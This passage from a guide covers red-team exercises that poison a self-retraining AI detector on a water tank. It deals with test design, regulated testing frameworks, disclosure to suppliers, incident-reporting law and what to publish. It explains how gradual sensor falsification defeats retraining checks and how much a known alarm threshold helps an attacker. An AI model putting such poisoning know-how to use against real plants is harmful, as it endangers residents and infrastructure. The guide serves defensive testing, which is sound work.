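The utility can limit this by using the offline simulation to set the size of the falsification, for example at the smallest offset that delays the alarm beyond 20 minutes. Someone whose pay and reputation do not depend on the result should make the final choice. Repeating one scenario unchanged every year also helps, because otherwise nobody can tell whether staff improved or the test got easier.

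Advance warning can also shorten detection times. Engineers who know that an exercise starts on Monday may compare the models every morning that week instead of once. For a no-notice exercise, the control team can pick the start date at random from a three-month period and ask staff afterwards what they had heard. If staff have to know, as they usually do when the exercise runs on a parallel copy, the report should include this beside the detection time.

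Bonuses can do the most damage. Suppose the utility pays a manager a bonus when the average detection time is below ten days. If the average excludes missed runs, it is nine days, and the manager gets the bonus even though staff missed four attacks. A formula that counts missed runs still encourages staff to report every odd reading as poisoning, which shortens detection time but increases false alarms. It also encourages anyone who notices a problem late not to say when it began.

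It is probably better not to tie pay to detection times. Managers could instead reward fixes that pass a retest set by someone else, or staff who promptly report a suspicion, even if it turns out to be wrong.

### The tests required of large financial firms

Regulated tests in finance reduce these temptations by taking several choices away from the firm. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on how financial firms withstand failures of their computer systems. Articles 26 and 27 require significant institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). These tests are red-team exercises based on intelligence about the attackers a firm is likely to face. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the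 criteria for which firms must be tested, along with rules on testers, scope, results and remediation.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to run such a test. An outside intelligence company writes the attack scenarios, and a test manager from the authority has to approve both the scenarios and the red team's plan. The red team then attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks without the defenders knowing about the test. Each system in scope has at least one "flag", an objective such as altering its data. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account, and must record this.

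Most of the reporting happens after the attack has ended.

| Document or meeting | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Red team report | Testers | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue team report | Defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Replay and joint exercise | Both teams | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Test summary | Control team | 8 weeks after the test manager has assessed both reports |
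| Remediation plan | Control team | The same 8 weeks |
| Attestation | Authority | After it has approved the summary and the plan |

The defenders receive the red team's report before they finish their own. They then list which of the attacker's steps they detected and attach the log entries that prove it. In the replay, the two teams go through the attack together. This procedure would suit a poisoning exercise, because defenders who learn the date of the first false record can search their logs again for the signs they missed.

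The ECB says that nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test. Firms therefore have less reason to seek an easy test, though they still have some because supervisors may follow up on the results. The attestation confirms only that the test followed the rules, so a customer or journalist who takes it as proof of good security is mistaken. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority lists the documents it examined and confirms that the firm took part. Authorities in other countries can then accept the test instead of demanding another.

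This is the most developed framework available, and the ECB notes that countries may extend it to utilities, but it fits poisoning imperfectly. A twelve-week test covers about three monthly retrainings, while the attacks on the simulated chemical plant needed 4 to 11 rounds. Giving the testers a leg-up, such as an already poisoned copy of the detector, could solve this. The three-year interval between tests is harder to adapt, because a detector that retrains nightly goes through about 1,100 versions in that time. An operator should therefore also repeat its simulation after any large change to the model or its data.

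A small waterworks can still follow two of the rules at almost no cost. A neighbouring utility could approve the scenario, and the defenders could write their own report with evidence for each detection they claim.

### Telling a supplier about a weakness

Suppose the simulation shows that a few days of false readings can silence a tank detector the utility bought. Other waterworks probably use the same product. The usual response is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and the two agree on a remedy and a date for telling others about the problem.

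The utility should send the model's version and checksum, its settings, the kind of false reading that worked, the number of runs and the result on clean data. It can leave out the tank's location and the town's water use. It should say whether it found a weakness or a corruption. A detector that learns too easily from false readings has a design weakness. If the supplier delivered an already poisoned model, every customer may have an incident, and the supplier has to warn them immediately.

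People who find ordinary software flaws commonly give the supplier 45 or 90 days before they publish. That works because a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and send out a patch. A poisoned model may have no such patch, because its fault is spread across many of the numbers it learned. Pawelczyk and colleagues found unlearning unreliable, and retraining works only if the supplier can find the false records. It may not have them if it adapted another company's model or trained on data that other customers keep confidential. A retrained model will also behave a little differently, so each plant has to test it again before use.

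Design weaknesses can be almost as awkward, since a lower alarm threshold won't suit customers with noisy sensors.

For these reasons, a single deadline for a fix makes little sense. The utility could ask for an acknowledgement within two working days, interim advice within a week and, within 90 days, either a corrected model or an explanation of why there is none. The interim advice matters most, because customers can protect themselves by switching off automatic retraining or going back to an older version long before a new model is ready.

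When a weakness has no remedy, a supplier has a fair reason to withhold the details of how the poison works, since they could help attackers. Other customers should still be told about the weakness, because they can use a fallback without knowing those details. Without a publication date, the supplier also has little reason to hurry. If the finder and the supplier cannot agree, an outside coordinator can help. NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive, requires each member state to appoint an incident response team that can mediate between them. CISA coordinates disclosures in the United States.

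Many of these arguments are easier to settle before the operator signs a contract. ECB recommends that firms make sure their service contracts allow tests on the supplier's infrastructure. For a bought model, the operator might also seek:

- a warning within 24 hours if the supplier suspects corrupted data or a corrupted model
- a record of where the training data came from, and access to older versions
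- retraining at the supplier's expense if it delivered the corruption
- freedom to tell regulators and other customers about a weakness after an agreed date

A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company. It could negotiate jointly with other utilities. Failing that, it can at least keep its own copy of every version it receives, if the licence permits.

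### What the law requires in December 2026

Operators have to keep exercise results separate from incidents, because most legal deadlines apply only to incidents. Every exercise document should carry the word "exercise" and a number from its own register. Operators should also leave times measured in exercises out of their statistics on real attacks, because including them would make the operator look better or worse than it is.

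#### The United States

The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require certain infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, neither duty applies until a final rule takes effect.

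CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far it departs from the 2024 proposal.

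Operators may still have other duties. The Transportation Security Administration already required certain pipeline, rail and transit operators to report to CISA, according to the agency's correction to the proposal (CISA, 2024), so Mascellino oversimplifies in writing that only federal civilian agencies currently have to do so. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different definitions and deadlines.

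Anyone else can report voluntarily. On 9 November, CISA announced a more detailed form with a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. None of these categories describes falsified sensor readings very well, so a utility that reports poisoning should explain in its own words which data the attacker changed and which models were trained on it.

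CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed rule, gives ten examples of incidents that operators would probably have to report and five that they would not. None involves a model's training data. The closest is an intrusion into business systems through a tampered software update, which is reportable even if no data is known to have been taken. The proposal also requires actual harm. If someone poisoned the tank detector but the tank never overflowed, the utility would have to argue about whether the corruption itself was serious harm, so reporting voluntarily would be simpler.

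#### The European Union

NIS2 covers energy, transport, drinking water and waste water, among other sectors, and member states apply it through their own laws. Under Article 23, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. Because potential harm is enough, NIS2 applies more clearly than the American proposal to a poisoned detector that has not yet missed anything.

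If the March attack had been real and the utility had been European, the utility would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of confirming the attack at 10:00 on 21 March. The notification would have been due at 10:00 on 24 March, two days before the detector was back in service. But a regulator might decide that the utility became aware of the attack at the first alert, at 14:00 on 19 March. The early warning would then have been due 20 hours before staff confirmed the attack. The utility should therefore log when staff first think a serious incident is likely, and send a short warning then instead of waiting until they are certain.

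NIS2 also requires management bodies to approve and oversee security measures, and operators to have procedures for assessing whether those measures work. A report on a poisoning exercise would be good evidence of such an assessment, though NIS2 does not require these exercises.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Developers of systems that keep learning in service must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A detector that retrains only on readings it did not flag arguably has this kind of feedback loop, which gradual poisoning exploits.

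High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the supplier, but a utility that builds a detector and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. Article 15 sets no maximum detection time and no poisoning budget to test against.

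None of this binds providers yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for these infrastructure systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. An operator that buys a detector in 2026 will probably still be using it when the duties apply, so it has good reason to ask now how the supplier tests for poisoning.

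### When an exercise finds or causes real harm

During an exercise, the control team may find signs of a real intruder, such as altered readings that have no exercise code and no entry in the red team's log. The control team should then stop the exercise, tell the defenders which events were part of it and hand the rest over as a real incident.

The ECB allows the head of the control team to suspend a bank's test, after consulting the authority's test manager, if someone discovers a real compromise. The control team will have arranged to stop defenders from contacting the police or other outside bodies during the test. It has to lift that restriction as soon as the compromise is discovered, because keeping it in place would help the intruder.

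Meanwhile, the legal deadlines start once the control team reasonably believes that a serious attack has occurred. If that happens at 11:00 on Tuesday, a 24-hour warning is due at 11:00 on Wednesday and a 72-hour report at 11:00 on Friday. Waiting for the defenders to reach the same conclusion by themselves would waste that time and could put the utility in breach. The utility opens a separate incident record starting at 11:00 on Tuesday, keeps the exercise log as evidence and treats the interrupted run as censored data.

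An exercise can also cause damage itself, as the 2026 tests that reached real companies' systems did. The control team then stops the exercise, switches the plant to its fallback and tells the people affected, including any supplier. Whether it must also file a cyber incident report depends on the country. The American proposal excludes harm done in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. CISA's example is an authorised penetration test that accidentally causes a real incident.

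That exclusion applies only if the owner or operator of the tested system requested the exercise. If a bought detector runs on the supplier's servers and the utility tests it without the supplier's permission, the utility could hardly rely on the exclusion. The exclusion also does not cover a real attacker whom the test reveals. If the utility shuts down pumps to stop that attacker, CISA would still treat any serious disruption that results as reportable.

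NIS2 has no similar exclusion in its definition of an incident, so a European utility whose exercise cuts off the water should assume it has to report. Rules on drinking water, flooding or workplace injuries may also apply in either place, because they generally do not depend on whether an attacker was involved. Before the exercise, the control team should agree with the utility's lawyers on which of these reports the utility might have to make, and keep the contact details somewhere that does not depend on the company network.

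## Publishing results

The water utility may have to report a real incident to its regulator, and it should tell its supplier about a weak detector. Hardly anyone else has a right to its exercise results. Other utilities, researchers and the people living below the tank could still use them, so the utility has to decide what to publish, when, and whether to name itself.

### What other people could do with the results

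Other plants that bought the same detector, or that retrain their own detectors in the same way, probably have the same weakness and could fix it if they knew about it. The supplier or an industry body can tell them privately, so publication helps only when the utility can't work out who needs to know.

Publishing results openly can reach people whom the publisher would not have thought to tell. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an advisory from November 2024, covers a three-month red-team exercise at an unnamed infrastructure organisation. The red team never reached the network that held the OT devices, but it could affect the integrity of data from those devices. The exercise was conventional and included no attempt to poison a model. But a data scientist who trains models on plant data stored in the office network will see that an attacker with the same access could poison those models.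 If CISA had sent its findings only to people it expected to need them, it would probably have chosen network administrators and left out data scientists.

Publication also lets operators compare results. The utility's median time to detect is 14 days, but its managers cannot tell whether that is good. Other utilities' figures would help if everyone measured the same thing. After the March exercise, the utility could have reported 20 days or 44 hours, depending on when it started counting. Operators therefore need to publish each detection time with the events that began and ended the count, the length of the runs and the kind of falsification.

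Residents could use the published results to check what the utility tells them. If its website says that AI reliably protects their homes from flooding, four missed attacks in ten runs don't fit that claim. A local councillor who reads the result can also ask what else would stop the pump. However, ten runs are too few for a safety rating.

### What an attacker could do with them

A utility that publishes the sentence "someone could gradually falsify a sensor" tells a capable attacker nothing new, because poisoning methods are already public. Kravchik and colleagues describe theirs in detail, and Zou and colleagues released the code for PoisonedRAG, their attack on retrieved documents.

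Published code doesn't include the details of a particular plant, which are harder to get. Publishing the plant's alarm threshold could give staff less time to notice an attack. In the pumping-station example, an attacker who knows the threshold needs eight monthly retrainings. An attacker who doesn't know it has to guess how far to falsify the readings each time, and too large a step can set off the alarm. A cautious attacker who halves the step needs about 16 retrainings, if the model shifts in proportion, so staff have another eight months to notice.

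The model type is also worth withholding, because the poisoned data that Kravchik and colleagues made for one design did not hide the attack from a model of another design. Keeping the retraining schedule secret helps mainly if retraining is rare or irregular.

CISA publishes a lot of technical detail about its red-team exercises, including the names of the tools used. It marked its 2023 and July 2024 advisories with a label for information that carries "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". This suggests that CISA sees little danger in describing known techniques used on an unnamed organisation. That is reasonable for attacks on Windows networks, since thousands of defenders can look for the same techniques. But a detailed report on a detector that one utility built for one tank would help few defenders and could point an attacker to a single target. The fact that code is already public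 is therefore a good reason to describe the method openly, but not to publish the plant's settings.

### Lawsuits, lost trust and easy tests

If the tank overflows a year after the utility publishes its results, the residents' lawyers will quote the results as proof that it knew of the danger. Keeping them internal offers less protection than it seems to, because a court may order the utility to hand them over. In either case, the most damaging fact would be that the utility knew about the weakness and did nothing. Publishing after a repair reduces this risk and shows that the utility looked for problems and dealt with them. The utility should still check whether its contract with the supplier restricts what it may say.

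Publishing can also reduce customers' trust. A headline about a water company that misses four attacks in ten would worry customers, who may not realise that a neighbouring company has never tested its detector. Few operators have published poisoning results, so there is little evidence on how customers react. They would probably react worse if they learned after a flood that the utility had withheld the result.

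A utility that has to publish under its own name could choose an easy scenario or stop running exercises. Published figures could then improve while defences got worse. One remedy is to register each exercise in advance with an independent body, giving the scenario, the number of runs and the result that would count as too slow. Registration would reveal when a utility had planned ten runs but reported only six.

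Anonymity also makes organisations more willing to share poor results. CISA's red-team advisories of 2023, 2024 and 2026 cover five unnamed organisations, and only the water utility detected the first break-in without being told about it. The organisations would probably not have agreed to publish most of these results under their own names. The advisories don't show how common such failures are, because four of the five organisations had asked to be tested and CISA publishes few of its results.

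### Between secrecy and full release

A utility can restrict who reads its results, remove its name, wait before publishing, or combine its figures with those of other operators. To restrict who reads the results, it can use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The right-hand column shows how the utility might use each label.

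| Label | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people the source gives it to | A call about an attack that may be under way |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The technical report for the supplier |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need it | Interim advice that the supplier may pass to customers |
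| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A summary for other utilities |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public summary |

The labels show how the source wants information shared, but they rely on recipients being honest. They don't encrypt anything or override a court order. A label can also be too strict. For example, a manager at another utility who receives a warning marked RED can't forward it to the engineer who runs the detector.

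#### Sharing within a sector

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects security information from companies in one sector and passes it on to the others. It can withhold the source's name and relay questions, so a neighbouring utility can ask what kind of sensor was involved without learning whose it was. However, the warning may never reach operators that aren't members, or companies in other sectors, such as a chemical plant that uses the same tank detector.

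A sector version can be simpler than the public one. Two days after CISA published its August 2026 advisory, WaterISAC posted a summary of a few paragraphs, written for small, stretched teams. It highlighted two gaps at the successful water utility, which stored some system passwords in readable text and had accounts without multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. A small waterworks can check for both without reading the full advisory.

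In October 2024, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, opened a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. At its launch, the scheme accepted reports of real incidents in AI systems already in use and gave members anonymised data. A poisoned detector in a working plant would qualify, but results from an exercise on a copy of the system would not. The utility should check MITRE's current terms before it plans to submit exercise results.

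#### Removing the name

Removing a name doesn't always hide the organisation. CISA's 2023 advisory describes a large infrastructure organisation with several sites around the United States, a description that fits many. But a waterworks with a self-trained detector on a tank above a housing estate could be identifiable from those details alone, since it might be the only one in its region. Before releasing an anonymous report, the utility could ask someone from another company to guess who wrote it, and remove details until the guess is wrong.

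#### Waiting

Delaying publication gives the operator time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. One copy of CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) is labelled AMBER+STRICT, with a note that CISA will publish it as CLEAR. The utility could also restrict its report at first and note that it will be published later, adding a date because a delay without one easily becomes permanent. It might wait until the repaired detector has passed its retest and the supplier's other customers have received interim advice. If the supplier has no remedy by the agreed date, the utility can publish the summary and withhold the details.

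#### Pooling the figures

An ISAC could collect results from many utilities and publish only the totals. Pooling would also make the figures more reliable. A hundred similar runs give a much narrower confidence interval than ten, though the gain is smaller if each utility used the same few engineers in all its runs. The runs need to be similar because an average over one utility that tested large falsifications and another that tested tiny ones would not represent either utility's results.

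Totals can still reveal one member's results. Suppose the ISAC reports in spring that five utilities detected 30 of 50 attacks, and in summer that six utilities detected 36 of 60. Anyone who knows which utility joined can subtract the first total from the second and learn that it detected six of ten. The ISAC can prevent this by waiting until several new members have reported before it updates the figures.

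### Legal protection in the United States

The main American law on sharing such information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers usually call CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency CISA. It covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. It exempts shared information from Freedom of Information Act requests and limits liability for sharing it. A company can also share a document without losing the right to keep it confidential as legal advice. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electric utilities, notes that the law also covers these utilities and gives some protection against antitrust claims over information sharing between competitors.

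Probably only part of an exercise report would count as information about a threat. A description of how false readings get past a retraining filter seems to qualify, but a record of how long staff took to notice them looks more like a performance record. The utility could put the two in separate documents and ask its lawyers about the second.

Congress has let this protection lapse repeatedly. The law expired on 30 September 2025. In February 2026, Congress renewed it retroactively through September 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, says a long-term renewal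 must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and include another short extension of the cyber information-sharing law, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). An operator planning to share results in 2027 should therefore check whether the law is still in force on the day it sends them, and should not rely on the law's protection alone for a long-term programme.

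An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, has no expiry date. Operators can voluntarily submit security information to CISA with a statement asking for protection. If CISA accepts the submission, it is exempt from public-records requests, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the operator's consent. Lawyers can still use the same facts if they obtain them independently, for example from the operator's own files.

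Neither law was written for public reports. An exemption from records requests no longer protects results once the utility posts them on its website, so its lawyers should review the public version separately.

### How CISA and the power industry publish

CISA writes its red-team advisories with the cooperation of the organisation it tested, which it does not name. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that each of the two organisations in the August 2026 advisory also received its own detailed findings report. The report gives the organisation the details it needs to make repairs, while everyone else can learn the techniques and lessons from the advisory.

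The published versions can still be blunt. In the November 2024 advisory, CISA criticised the organisation's leaders for giving low priority to a weakness that their own security staff had found. The red team got in through a web shell (a small program for controlling a server remotely) that was apparently left over from an earlier security test. Operators running poisoning exercises can learn from this without knowing whose server it was, because they could leave a poisoned model behind in the same way.

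Publication can be slow. CISA published the 2023 advisory within about a year of the test, but the advisory on the SILENTSHIELD assessment, which began in early 2023, didn't appear until July 2024. Such delays matter little when the lesson is to keep logs for longer, but they would matter more for a flaw in a detector that other plants are still using. Starks says these advisories are rare, so operators can't rely on CISA for regular results.

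GridEx is a North American exercise in which power companies practise responding to cyber and physical attacks on the grid. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), runs it every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC released its lessons-learned report in March 2026. The association's list of its contents includes the scenario, participation figures, observations, recommendations and planned improvements for the 2027 exercise, but not response times.

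NERC can publish an uncomfortable finding without blaming one company because its exercise has so many participants. In part of the scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. According to Utility Dive, participants complained that government agencies gave varied guidance on which laws applied and which detection technology was legal. NERC told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

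NERC had a good reason to publicise this unfixed weakness. Utilities can't fix it themselves because it depends on federal rules, and attackers can already read those rules. The same reasoning could apply to poisoning if, for example, many utilities found that their suppliers refused to reveal where training data came from. It would not justify publishing a threshold that a utility could change next week.

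Organizers can also name an exercise's participants without identifying which ones failed. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023) includes a participant list for a national cyber exercise held in March 2022 with more than 2,000 participants. Such a list is of little use to an attacker if the findings are pooled. The GridEx and Cyber Storm reports can serve as models for the form of a report, but they offer no detection times to compare because neither exercise is a poisoning study.

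### What belongs in each version

The table sorts the contents of a poisoning report by the widest audience that can usually have them.

| Content | Widest usual audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scenario | Public | Researchers have already described it |
| Number and length of runs, including undetected ones | Public | Nobody can judge the result without them |
| Overall times to detect, contain and recover | Public, preferably after the repair | They show how long an attacker might have, but not how to attack |
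| General lessons | Public | Other operators can act on them |
| The check that failed, and why | Sector | Other operators need it to test their own checks |
| Smallest poisoning budget that worked | Sector, after the repair | It helps others plan tests, but also tells an attacker how much is enough |
| Alarm thresholds, retraining schedule and model design | Internal, and the supplier | They save an attacker guesswork |
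| Names of sensors, data feeds and data suppliers | Internal, and the supplier | They show an attacker where to start |
| Unfixed weaknesses | People who can fix them or protect themselves | Others can do little except exploit them |
| Poisoned files and the program that made them | The control team and the model engineers | They could be used in an attack |

A median detection time of 14 days over all runs is fairly harmless to publish. A breakdown by size of falsification should stay internal, because an attacker could use it to choose the size that takes longest to detect.

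### One finding in three versions

The utility's internal version could read as follows.

> In ten 30-day runs on the parallel copy, testers falsified the level sensor on the north tank. Staff confirmed the poisoning in six runs, on days 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 21, and missed it in four. Six days of false readings delay the alarm beyond 20 minutes, so only three detections came in time. The detector retrains at 03:00 on 60 days of readings, and its alarm threshold is 12 centimetres. In all four missed runs, the weekly check compared the new model with one only a week old. The weakness remains open until 30 June, when engineers will start using a model frozen before the tests.

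The sector version leaves out the tank, the threshold and the schedule, but keeps the reason the check failed.

> TLP:GREEN. A water utility tested a tank detector that retrains automatically on recent readings. Testers gradually falsified one sensor's readings on an isolated copy. Staff confirmed the poisoning in six of ten 30-day runs, but in only three did they confirm it before it could have led to an overflow. The median time to confirmation, counting the four misses, was 14 days. Staff knew they were watching a test copy. The weekly check failed because it compared each model only with the previous week's. Utilities with similar checks should also compare new models with a much older one.

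The utility publishes the third version in October, after a second round of tests.

> The utility tested whether its staff would notice if someone tampered with the data behind a tank alarm. The tests used a copy and did not affect the water supply. Staff noticed the tampering in six of ten 30-day tests, but in only three of them before it could have led to a flood. Staff knew about the tests, so they might take longer to notice a real attack. The utility has since improved its checks, and staff noticed the tampering in nine of ten further tests in September. Twenty tests are too few to give a reliable success rate.

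Anyone who has both shorter versions can match the figures and work out which utility wrote the anonymous one. The sector version therefore has to be safe even if readers know the utility's name. This one is safe because by October the utility has replaced the weekly check described in it.

Some further cuts would mislead readers. If the utility left out the four undetected runs, it could write that staff noticed the first round of tampering after nine days on average, which is true only of the six runs they detected. If it left out the deadline, six detections in ten runs would sound like six prevented floods, when staff would have been in time to prevent three. If it left out that the tests used a copy, residents might think the utility had put their homes at risk.

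Readers need the results of both rounds to judge the improvement. Staff detected six of ten attacks in the first round and nine of ten in September. The September result would look excellent on its own, but the increase may be partly luck. If the new checks had made no difference and staff had still detected 15 of the 20 attacks overall, nine or more of those detections would fall in the second round by chance about 15% of the time.

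Leaving out the tank's name or the alarm threshold doesn't change anyone's view of how safe the tank is. The utility can test its public version by asking an outsider who has read only that version, and an engineer who knows the full results, how many of the next ten attacks staff would catch in time. If the outsider expects staff to catch many more than the engineer does, the public version has left out something that matters.
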